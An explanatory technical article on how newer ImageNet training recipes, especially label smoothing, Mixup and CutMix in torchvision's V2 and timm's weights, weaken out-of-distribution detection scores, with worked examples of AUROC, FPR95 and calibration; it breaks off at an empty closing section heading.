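# How modern ImageNet training recipes affect confidence scores and out-of-distribution detection

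## Confidence scores, features and how separation is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that lie outside what a classifier learned. In image recognition, it is usually tested on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, birds and household objects. A classifier trained on it gives every picture one of those 1,000 labels, even a chest X-ray, because there is no label for "none of these". Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) if its content belongs to none of the training classes, and in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one. Poor picture quality does not make an input OOD in this sense. A blurred dog is still a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), and a good system should still label it.

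Since about 2021, ImageNet classifiers have gained several points of accuracy from softened labels, blended images, stronger augmentation and longer training schedules. These changes also alter the numbers inside the network that an out-of-distribution detector uses, and affect some of those numbers more than others.

The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for image $x$, which is higher for familiar content, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the system accepts the classifier's label; otherwise it flags the image as unknown. Setting the threshold requires no OOD examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) choose it so that a large share of ID images, typically 95%, pass. A detector like this, which works on a trained classifier without retraining it, is called post-hoc.

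### One image, from pixels to probabilities

Take ResNet-50, the convolutional network on which much of this research rests. Its layers turn a 224 × 224 pixel image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the features $f$. The last layer is linear:

$$v = Wf + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix with one row per class, $b$ holds one constant per class, and $v$ contains 1,000 raw numbers, the logits. Each logit is the dot product of a class's row with the features, plus that class's constant. A logit is therefore large when the feature vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as the row. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

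$$p_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_i e^{v_i}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest gap between the largest logit and the rest becomes a top probability close to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

### Four scores

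Despite that result, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top probability as a detection score. Their maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_j p_j$$

and it remains the baseline for the field. Their argument was that a probability can mislead when read alone and still be useful for comparison. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, gave photographs of unrelated scenes an average top probability of 72%, which looks like fair confidence. Yet a random CIFAR-10 image outscored a random scene photograph 95% of the time.

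MSP has a weakness that grows with the number of classes. Many ImageNet classes look alike, and a perfectly ordinary photograph of a terrier may split its probability between two terrier breeds. Its MSP is then low although nothing about the image is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, suggested skipping softmax and using the maximum logit score (MLS):

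$$S_{\text{MLS}} = \max_j v_j$$

On CIFAR-10, the switch made almost no difference to the pairwise measure just used (90.22% against 90.08%). With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and photographs of textures as the unknown images, it raised the measure from 80% to 87%.

The energy score uses all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_j e^{v_j}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy with the opposite sign, following physics, so what serves as the score is their negative energy. The sum is at least as large as its biggest term, and with 1,000 classes the energy score exceeds the MLS by at most $\log 1000$, about 6.9. In practice the two scores usually behave alike. Liu and colleagues also derive an identity that ties all three scores together:

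$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MLS}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

ID images tend to have both a higher MLS and a higher energy score than OOD images. The log of the MSP is the MLS minus the energy score, so much of this evidence cancels out. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" compares an image from CIFAR-10 with an image of a house number. Their MSPs were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

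The KNN score (for k-th nearest neighbour) makes no use of logits. Sun and colleagues first run every training image through the network and store its features, scaled to unit length: $z = f / \lVert f \rVert$. For a new image they compute $z$ in the same way, sort the stored vectors by distance, and take the distance to the k-th closest, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

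An image whose features are far from those of every training image gets a low score. The feature vectors are scaled to unit length, so the distance between them depends only on the angle, not on their original lengths. Sun and colleagues report that the method works because of this scaling and compact features, and that the plain distance performed poorly.

### What leaves a ranking intact

A threshold rule depends only on the order of the scores. If a recipe halves every score, halving the threshold makes the detector accept exactly the same images as before. So a drop in a model's typical confidence or logit is not by itself evidence of worse detection.

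The table shows how the scores are calculated for two made-up images, A and B, in a classifier with three classes. For A, the logits are 4, 2 and 0, so the MLS is 4. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, so the MSP is 54.6 / 63.0 = 0.867 and the energy score is log 63.0 = 4.14.

| Image | Logits | MSP | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 4 | 4.14 |
| B | 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.859 | 3 | 3.15 |
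| A, logits doubled | 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 8 | 8.02 |
| B, logits doubled | 6, 1, 1 | 0.987 | 6 | 6.01 |
| B, 2 added to each logit | 5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.859 | 5 | 5.15 |

Doubling all logits leaves A ahead of B on MLS, because multiplying by a positive constant never changes the MLS ranking, but it reverses their order on MSP. A has one fairly close rival class and one distant one, while B has two at a middling distance. Larger logits give the nearest rival more weight and the others less, which favours B. Scaling the logits can also change the energy ranking, though it does not here.

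Practitioners routinely use temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$ chosen to make the probabilities fit held-out data. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. When $T$ is very large, the MSP ranking approaches a ranking by the largest logit minus the average logit. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that this return to logit space was the key to ODIN, an early detector that applies softmax at a high temperature.

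The last row of the table shows the opposite case. Adding 2 to each of B's logits leaves its MSP unchanged, since softmax depends only on differences between logits, but lifts B above A on both MLS and energy. Such shifts change the MLS and energy rankings only if they differ between images. Xiong, Xu and Yao remark in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* that subtracting the same constant from every logit of every image leaves detection unchanged.

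None of these operations affects KNN scores, because they all take place after the features are computed. Even replacing $W$ and $b$ entirely would leave every image's KNN score unchanged. A training recipe can therefore degrade the logits with almost no effect on KNN, or damage the features in a way that no change to the last layer can fix.

### AUROC, FPR95 and ECE

Separability is how well a score ranks ID images above OOD images. The most common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random ID image scores above a random OOD image. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 50%. Suppose four ID images score 9, 8, 6 and 5, and four OOD images score 7, 4, 3 and 1. The ID image scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs (6 and 5 are both below 7), so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%.

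FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD images accepted at a single operating point, where the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. With only four ID images, the threshold has to accept all of them, so it is 5, the lowest ID score. One of the four OOD images is also accepted, which makes FPR95 25%. If the lowest ID score were 2 instead of 5, AUROC would fall to 75%, while FPR95 would rise to 75% because that one image lowers the threshold. On real test sets, the least confident ID images likewise determine FPR95.

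FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, replacing MSP with energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but worsened AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%. Papers also differ in which images they count as positives. Sun and colleagues count ID images, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD images. The choice makes no difference to AUROC, but the second convention, read literally, turns FPR95 into the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Comparing FPR95 figures across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

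Neither measure reflects how rare OOD images are in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 50%. It flags 50 of the OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution ones, so only about one in eleven flagged images is OOD.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures something else: whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

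$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For example, a model might make ten predictions. Five have confidence 0.9 and four of those are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The other five have confidence 0.6 and three are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, or 5%. ECE is normally reported for ID images only.

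### Calibration, error ranking and OOD ranking

"Good uncertainty" in a model can refer to at least three properties that don't always occur together: calibration, ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, and ranking ID images above OOD images.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that calibration and ranking are logically independent. A classifier with 76% accuracy that assigned a confidence of 0.76 to every image would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for picking out errors. If the same classifier's confidences all lay between 0.50 and 0.51, with every correct prediction scored above every wrong one, they would separate errors perfectly but be poorly calibrated. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that only ranking matters for a system that just accepts or rejects predictions, since a suitable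 threshold can be chosen on validation data.

Selective classification depends on ranking correct predictions above wrong ones, because the system declines to answer on the images it scores lowest. It applies even when every image belongs to a known class. Coverage is the share of images the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. If a classifier gets 24 of 100 images wrong, and rejecting the 20 lowest-scored images removes 14 of those errors, coverage is 80% and risk is 10/80, or 12.5%.

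How much error ranking and OOD ranking differ depends on the score. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) computed separate AUROCs over 56 ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 models and four groups of OOD images. Besides MSP and KNN, they highlighted GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from the network's intermediate layers.

| Score | Correct above wrong (ID only) | Correctly classified ID above OOD | Misclassified ID above OOD |
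|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

MSP is the best of the three at detecting classification errors, and slightly better than the other two at separating correctly classified ID images from OOD images. It loses this advantage when misclassified ID images are included, because it ranks many of them below OOD images. GRAM detects errors no better than chance, so misclassified images don't worsen its OOD detection.

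Whether MSP's behaviour is a fault depends on the application. The standard OOD test treats a misclassified ID image as one the detector should accept. Jaeger and colleagues object that this rewards a score for letting errors through, when most users want to avoid wrong answers whatever their cause. In their benchmark, which counted several kinds of failure, plain MSP performed best overall. But the separate OOD ranking is the right measure when one mistake is more harmful than the other, as when confusing two terriers is harmless but labelling a foreign object as a terrier is not. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using two scores, each with its own threshold, one for each kind of mistake. In their tests, the additional OOD score helped considerably when the unknown images were very different from the training classes, but little when they were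 similar.

Their opening example shows that a training recipe can improve one property while worsening another. They trained one small network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and blends the labels. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD, but made MSP worse at ranking the network's own errors. The example covers only one architecture and one very easy kind of unknown image, so it is weak evidence about ImageNet.

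### The test sets and OpenOOD

Most of the ImageNet results come from OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark and open-source codebase by Zhang and colleagues that runs nearly 40 detection methods on the same data. For ImageNet-1K, it uses 45,000 of the validation images as the ID test set and keeps 5,000 for tuning. It groups its OOD test sets into near-OOD, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which do not. The 1,000 classes are so varied that resemblance is hard to judge by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues divided the sets by how hard each was for existing detectors to detect.

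The near-OOD group has two sets:

- SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet-1K, that are not among the 1,000 classes.
- NINCO contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, and according to *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) people checked each one by hand for stray ImageNet objects, a fault of earlier sets.

The far-OOD group has three:

- iNaturalist supplies photographs of species from the natural world.
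- Textures consists of 5,640 close-ups of surfaces in 47 categories, such as might be striped or cracked.
- OpenImage-O is a varied selection from the Open Images collection, of which OpenOOD reserves 1,763 images for tuning detectors.

Training on all of ImageNet repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so the benchmark also includes ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 of the 1,000 classes that is tested against the same five OOD sets. Researchers tend to use this subset when they retrain a network once for each ingredient of a recipe.

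## The newer training recipes and the loss of separation in their checkpoints

A post-hoc detector works on a network that has already been trained, so it matters which recipe produced the network, and that is not always obvious. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, distributes two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50. Both have 25,557,032 parameters and a file size of 97.8 MB, according to PyTorch's *resnet50*. The older set, V1, was trained with a simple recipe and labels 76.1% of the validation images correctly. The newer set, V2, labels 80.9% correctly, but it is far worse at telling ID from OOD images with several common detection scores.

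### Which weights a program loads

Torchvision calls the two sets `IMAGENET1K_V1` and `IMAGENET1K_V2`. Which one a program gets depends on how it asks:

- `resnet50()` loads no trained weights at all.
- `resnet50(weights="DEFAULT")` loads V2.
- `resnet50(pretrained=True)`, the form in older code, loads V1.

PyTorch has deprecated the last form, according to its *Models and pre-trained weights*. A developer who updates old code to use `DEFAULT` also changes the training recipe. Accuracy rises by almost five points, but a detection threshold tuned on V1 is no longer valid. PyTorch also warns that `DEFAULT` may point to different weights in later versions, so naming the weights explicitly is safer.

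Torchvision's version numbers show only the order in which it released weights for each architecture. It labels its weights for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and for the transformers Swin-T and ViT-B/16 as V1 because they were the first it released for those models. Xiong and colleagues list the same three models as V2. ResNet-18 has only V1 weights. The recipe linked beside each set of weights in the documentation is a better guide to how the weights were trained than the version number.

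Torchvision also resizes images to 256 pixels for V1 but 232 for V2 before cropping the central 224 × 224. A fair comparison uses each set of weights with its own preprocessing, which is available through `weights.transforms()`.

If a ResNet-50 checkpoint has no record of its training recipe, its accuracy on the ImageNet validation images is usually enough to tell whether the recipe was the old one or a new one, but not which new one, since many of the new recipes reach between 79% and 81%.

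### The V2 recipe, step by step

PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the V2 recipe and includes a table of how accuracy grew as the developers added each ingredient.

| Step | Setting | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe (V1) | 90 epochs, batches of 256, learning rate 0.1, divided by 10 every 30 epochs | 76.130% | |
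| Learning rate | Batches of 1,024; rate 0.5, with 5 epochs of warm-up and a smooth cosine decay | 76.494% | 0.364 |
| TrivialAugment | One random distortion per image, at random strength | 76.806% | 0.312 |
| Longer training | 600 epochs | 78.606% | 1.800 |
| Random Erasing | Blanks out part of an image with probability 0.1 | 78.796% | 0.190 |
| Label smoothing | Strength 0.1 | 79.114% | 0.318 |
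| Mixup | α = 0.2 | 79.232% | 0.118 |
| CutMix | α = 1.0 | 79.510% | 0.278 |
| Weight decay | 0.00002 instead of 0.0001, and none on normalisation layers | 80.036% | 0.526 |
| Smaller training crops | 176 pixels instead of 224 | 80.196% | 0.160 |
| Weight averaging (EMA) | Running average of the weights, decay 0.99998, updated every 32 steps | 80.450% | 0.254 |
| Test-time resizing | 232 pixels instead of 256 | 80.674% | 0.224 |
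| Repeated augmentation | 4 differently distorted copies of each image | 80.858% | 0.184 |

Three of these ingredients, label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, change the labels. Label smoothing at strength 0.1 takes a tenth of the target probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all 1,000 classes, so the true class has a target of 0.9001 and every other class has 0.0001. Mixup works like CutMix, but blends two whole images instead of pasting in a patch. The V2 recipe applies one of the two at random, with equal probability. The α values control how even the blends are. With Mixup's α of 0.2, most images consist largely of one of the two originals, while CutMix's α of 1.0 makes every mixing proportion equally likely.

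Each gain in the last column is measured on top of everything above it, so a different order would give different gains, and dropping label smoothing would not necessarily lose the 0.318 points listed for it. PyTorch's developers call the table an idealised and oversimplified version of the path they actually took. Longer training has the largest gain, 1.8 points, but the developers call that figure overstated because 600 epochs of the old recipe would not have produced it. The long schedule helps in combination with the new learning rate and stronger augmentation. The developers also introduced it early because the later ingredients need many epochs to work.

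Some of the smaller gains are also close to the normal variation between training runs. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained a ResNet-50 100 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. The gain from Mixup in PyTorch's table, 0.118 points, is about one standard deviation, and PyTorch generally reported the best of three runs.

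In the same work, Wightman and colleagues found direct evidence that an ingredient's value depends on the rest of the recipe. They tested three recipes of different lengths with and without label smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy from 80.22% to 80.38% with 600 epochs, lowered it from 79.85% to 79.58% with 300 epochs, and made almost no difference with 100 epochs (78.06% without, 77.99% with).

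Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix together account for 0.71 of the 4.73 points of accuracy gain. When Xiong and colleagues later added the ingredients one at a time, these three caused most of the loss of separation. The table suggests that a recipe without them could keep most of the accuracy gain, but measuring how much would require a training run without them.

### The timm recipes

The other large source of ImageNet checkpoints is timm, a model library that Ross Wightman started. "ResNet strikes back" describes timm's main recipes for ResNet-50. A1, A2 and A3 differ mostly in training length, and four alternatives use other optimizers.

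| Recipe | Epochs | Loss | Label smoothing | Mixup α | CutMix α | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 600 | BCE | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 80.4% |
| A2 | 300 | BCE | none | 0.1 | 1.0 | 79.8% |
| A3 | 100 | BCE | none | 0.1 | 1.0 | 78.1% |
| B | 600 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.2 | none | 79.4% |
| C.1 | 800 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 79.8% |
| C.2 | 800 | cross-entropy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 80.0% |
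| D | 600 | BCE | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 79.8% |

All seven use Mixup, and all but B also use CutMix, so all of them train on mixed labels. A2 and A3 do not use label smoothing. All seven also use RandAugment, which applies several random distortions to an image, and B, C and D add Random Erasing.

The choice of loss also matters. V1 and V2 use cross-entropy, which compares the softmax probabilities with a target that adds up to one. The A recipes use binary cross-entropy (BCE), which treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question and converts each logit into a probability independently. Suppose Mixup blends 70% of a terrier with 30% of a bus. Under cross-entropy, the targets are 0.7 and 0.3. The A recipes set both targets to 1, before any label smoothing, on the reasoning that a person could probably recognise both objects. In A2, this raised accuracy by about 0.3 points compared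 with targets that add up to one.

Unlike cross-entropy, BCE also constrains the overall level of an image's logits, which MLS and the energy score depend on. Adding a constant to all the logits changes the BCE loss but not the cross-entropy loss.

The name of a timm checkpoint identifies its training recipe. In `resnet50.a1_in1k`, `a1` stands for the recipe and `in1k` for ImageNet-1K. The weights tagged `tv_in1k` and `tv2_in1k` have the same accuracies as torchvision's V1 and V2 weights. Loading a model by its full name, including the tag, avoids relying on the library's default.

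The tags are only approximate, however. Hugging Face's *HParams*, a page of the timm documentation, says they "(roughly)" relate a model to a family of settings. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* identifies its recipe as the one published as B, but the checkpoint scores 78.8% at 224 pixels, while the paper reports 79.4% for B. The checkpoint tagged `b2k` is much closer, at 79.38%.

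The cards also omit some of what a detector's user needs. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* gives the optimizer, the BCE loss and the shape of the learning-rate schedule, but not the smoothing, the mixing or the number of epochs. The `ra` card omits the loss too, and Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.c2_in1k* refers to the C recipes for the rest. In practice, users can get the recipe's letter from the card and the settings from the paper. Accuracies are comparable only at the same image size, since the A1 checkpoint scores 80.4% at 224 pixels and 81.2% at 288, the test size on its card.

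### V1 against V2 on the same test

For this comparison, Xiong and colleagues ran torchvision's published weights for several architectures through OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test without retraining. The table below shows the AUROCs for ResNet-50, averaged across the near-OOD and far-OOD results. Besides the scores already introduced, it includes GEN, a form of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities; ASH, which reshapes the features before the last layer; and ViM and NNGuide, which combine features with logits.

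| Score | V1 | V2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 80.64% | 79.91% | −0.73 |
| GEN | 83.31% | 82.46% | −0.85 |
| MSP | 80.63% | 77.01% | −3.62 |
| MLS | 83.02% | 72.84% | −10.18 |
| NNGuide | 86.68% | 65.77% | −20.91 |
| ViM | 82.38% | 57.01% | −25.37 |
| Energy | 82.68% | 52.88% | −29.80 |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | −30.44 |

Xiong and colleagues describe the fall in AUROC from V1 to V2 as 12%. This is a relative figure for MLS, whose AUROC falls 10.18 points from 83.02.

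V2's performance depends heavily on the choice of score. It is barely better than chance with the energy score, but nearly as good as V1 with GEN or KNN. MLS and energy usually behave alike, yet they are 20 points apart on V2. Much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images therefore survives the newer recipe, but some scores miss it.

Some loss of separation remains even with a well-chosen score. The best result in the table is 86.68% for V1 (NNGuide) and 82.46% for V2 (GEN), a gap of about four points. This comparison slightly overstates the performance of both checkpoints because it selects the best score for each using the test data.

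With MLS, AUROC falls more on far-OOD images, which should be easier to detect, than on near-OOD images. Far-OOD AUROC drops from 89.58% to 76.47%, and near-OOD AUROC from 76.46% to 69.20%. Averaged over the two groups, FPR95 rises from 53% to 85%. Xiong and colleagues do not specify which images they count as positives, but random scores would produce an FPR95 of 95% either way, so a detector at 85% is of little use.

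This comparison shows that the V2 checkpoint separates worse, but not why, because the recipes differ in about a dozen ways. With only one checkpoint per recipe, it also can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. A drop of 10 or 30 points is very unlikely to be chance, but the differences of less than a point for KNN and GEN could be.

### Other architectures

Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in four more convolutional networks, using MLS:

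| Architecture | Accuracy, V1 → V2 | Near-OOD AUROC, V1 → V2 | Far-OOD AUROC, V1 → V2 | Change in average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% → 80.9% | 76.5% → 69.2% | 89.6% → 76.5% | −10.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% → 72.2% | 72.0% → 73.9% | 88.7% → 80.7% | −3.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% → 81.2% | 78.5% → 72.1% | 89.4% → 79.3% | −8.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.5% → 81.6% | 78.7% → 66.6% | 89.0% → 68.3% | −16.4 |
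| RegNet | 80.4% → 83.0% | 78.6% → 72.1% | 88.1% → 78.4% | −8.1 |

Every network gained accuracy and lost far-OOD separation, but larger accuracy gains did not consistently come with larger losses. WideResNet-50 gained less accuracy than ResNet-50 and lost considerably more AUROC.

MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, is the exception on near-OOD images, where its AUROC rose by almost two points. But its FPR95 got slightly worse, from 73.0% to 74.3%, so the improvement came at other thresholds. MobileNetV2 also gained only 0.3 points of accuracy from its new weights, far less than the other networks.

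GEN also held up across architectures, losing 0.9 points on RegNet and 1.6 on MobileNetV2. On RegNet, however, NNGuide fell from 87.09%, the best V1 result among the scores tested there, to 42.82%, which is worse than random ranking.

The evidence for transformers is thinner. In their introduction, Xiong and colleagues include Swin-T and ViT-B/16 among the architectures that follow the trend, but torchvision has no weights from the simple recipe for either model or for ConvNeXt, so their results have no V1 baseline. With MLS, the average AUROC is 80.5% for ConvNeXt, 80.2% for Swin-T and 75.9% for ViT-B/16. These figures are lower than those of most V1 convolutional networks, but the architecture could be responsible as easily as the recipe. Retraining only the last layer, without smoothing or mixing, raised ViT-B/16's AUROC by about ten points, which is indirect evidence that the recipe is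 responsible.

Xiong and colleagues also tested one timm checkpoint, ResNet-50 with the A1 recipe, and got an AUROC of 82.43% with MLS and 81.81% with energy. They do not say in their supplement whether these figures are averages over near-OOD and far-OOD images or results for only one group. If they are averages, A1 is almost level with V1. They may well be far-OOD results, because the same checkpoint reaches 88% to 90% with a retrained last layer, higher than any of the paper's averages for those scores. If they are far-OOD results, A1 falls between V1 (89.58%) and V2 (76.47%) on MLS.

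On either reading, the energy score did not collapse on A1 as it did on V2, where its AUROC on far-OOD images is about 51%. Yet both recipes use label smoothing, Mixup, CutMix and 600 epochs. A1's BCE loss is a plausible reason for the difference, since it fixes the level of the logits, but A1 also uses a different optimizer and different image distortions, and nobody has varied the loss alone in this comparison. The ingredients of a recipe can therefore be a reason to test a checkpoint, but they aren't enough to predict the result.

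### Why detection benchmarks stayed with V1

Xiong and colleagues observe that almost all leading detection methods rely on torchvision's V1 weights, even though these weights give lower accuracy. They do not give a reason, but the need to compare with earlier results probably explains much of it. PyTorch announced the new ResNet-50 weights in November 2021, after detectors such as the energy score had already appeared with results on older networks. To compare a new method fairly with its predecessors, researchers need to test it on the same network, especially when changing the weights moves AUROC by more than most new detectors do. For years, the usual `pretrained=True` also loaded V1 by default.

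A published ranking of detectors may not apply to the checkpoint that a current program loads. For example, ASH beats plain MLS by about one point on the V1 checkpoint but trails it by 19 points on V2.

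## Label smoothing and the largest logit

Label smoothing is the simplest of the three V2 ingredients that change the labels. Its effect on the logits follows from a short calculation and begins to explain why the newer checkpoints separate known from unknown images poorly.

### The gap that minimises the loss

Ordinary training gives each image a one-hot target $y$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing with strength $a$ mixes this target with an equal share for each of the $K$ classes:

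$$t_k = (1-a)\,y_k + \frac{a}{K}$$

V2 uses $a = 0.1$, which with 1,000 classes gives the targets of 0.9001 and 0.0001 mentioned earlier.

The cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, and its gradient with respect to the logit $v_k$ is $p_k - t_k$. The loss is therefore lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so at the optimum the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by

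$$\ln\frac{1-a+a/K}{a/K} = \ln\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

With one-hot targets, no finite gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones minimizes the loss. The target probability for each wrong class is exactly 0, which softmax only approaches as the gap grows without limit. The table compares the two losses for an image whose 999 wrong-class logits are all equal.

| Logit gap | Probability of true class | One-hot loss | Smoothed loss |
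|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.9% | 2.045 | 2.545 |
| 9.105 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 1.015 |
| 15 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 1.499 |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 0.000002 | 1.998 |

Training with one-hot targets keeps widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others on images the network already classifies correctly, though by smaller and smaller amounts. Under label smoothing, widening that gap from 9.1 to 15 raises the loss by almost half.

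Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, write the difference between the two losses as a single term, where $\bar v$ is the average of all the image's logits:

$$L_{\text{smoothed}} = L_{\text{one-hot}} + a\,(v_{\text{true}} - \bar v)$$

Label smoothing adds a penalty of 0.1 to the loss for every unit by which the true class's logit exceeds the average logit, however large the gap already is.

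The optimum fixes only the differences between logits, not their overall level. In practice the average logit can stay close to zero, as it did in a ResNet-50 that Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained with smoothing for *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. If the average is zero, a gap of 9.1 means an MLS of about 9.1. The binary cross-entropy loss in timm's A1 recipe also fixes the level. With the same two targets, its optimum is a logit of about 2.2 for the true class and −9.2 for each of the others. So two checkpoints trained with a smoothing strength of 0.1 can have very different typical logits.

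### Why smoothing can improve calibration

Researchers first became interested in these logits because of calibration. A network trained on one-hot targets tends to become overconfident because its training loss keeps falling as its confidence approaches 100%, even if its accuracy on new images has stopped improving. With label smoothing, the loss starts to rise once confidence on a training image passes 90%.

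Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) measured how label smoothing affects the calibration of Inception-v4, a convolutional network, on ImageNet in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*. Smoothing at strength 0.1 cut the ECE from 7.1% to 3.5% and left accuracy at 80.9%. Temperature scaling with $T = 1.4$ reduced the unsmoothed network's ECE even more, to 2.2%. A developer who only wants calibrated probabilities can therefore use temperature scaling after training instead of label smoothing.

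The 90% ceiling also doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, so the best smoothing strength varies. For a smaller network on CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues reduced the ECE from 15.0% to 2.4% with a strength of 0.05. Too much smoothing makes a network underconfident, which raises the ECE again.

Smoothing also removes information from the logits. One-hot targets let the wrong-class logits differ widely, so a picture of a poodle can have a much higher logit for another dog breed than for a fish. Smoothed targets give all wrong classes the same probability and push their logits towards a common value. The features of each class's training images also form tighter clusters.

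### Why correct predictions lose the most

Label smoothing can harm a ranking of images by largest logit because it lowers that logit more for some images than for others. Xia and colleagues show this unequal effect by comparing the gradients of the losses with and without smoothing.

For any logit, the smoothed gradient minus the ordinary one is $a(y_k - 1/K)$. Gradient descent moves logits against the gradient, so a positive difference means that smoothing pushes the logit down. The largest logit belongs to the predicted class, which leaves two cases:

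- If the prediction is correct, the difference is $a(1 - 1/K)$, or 0.0999 in the V2 setting.
- If the prediction is wrong, the difference is $-a/K$, or −0.0001.

Label smoothing pushes down the logit of a training image's true class. This is the largest logit when the image is classified correctly. When the image is misclassified, the largest logit belongs to another class, and smoothing barely affects it.

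Some images are ambiguous, and people might label the same picture differently. Let $q$ be the true probability of the predicted class, meaning the chance that it is the right label for such an image. Averaged over the possible labels, the extra gradient on the largest logit is

$$a\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Two images can both have an MSP of 0.9 even though the network has a 95% chance of being right about the first and only a 50% chance for the second. The extra gradient is then 0.0949 for the first and 0.0499 for the second, so smoothing pushes the largest logit down almost twice as hard for the more reliable prediction. This narrows or reverses the difference used to separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

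The argument depends on the network fitting some images better than others. A network that learned the smoothed targets perfectly would predict $(1-a)q + a/K$ for its chosen class. This value increases with $q$, so ranking images by it would give the correct order. The harm comes from images where confidence does not track $q$.

Xia and colleagues checked the result on images outside the training set. Among predictions with the same MSP, a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing had higher largest logits when it was wrong than when it was right. Without smoothing, the largest logits were roughly alike in the two groups. This supports the explanation, although the gradient at one moment of training isn't enough to predict where the logits end up after 120 epochs.

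Zhou and colleagues split the label smoothing penalty into two parts. One compares the true class's logit with the logits below it, and the other compares it with any logits above it, which exist only when the prediction is wrong. They trained a small vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on ImageNet without Mixup or CutMix. It reached 74.21% accuracy without smoothing and 75.91% with it. The first part alone gave 75.98%, while the second alone reduced accuracy to 73.63%. When they applied the penalty to the largest logit instead of the true class's logit, accuracy rose to 76.12%. The accuracy gain from smoothing therefore doesn't depend on treating right and wrong predictions differently.

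### Rejecting errors on ImageNet

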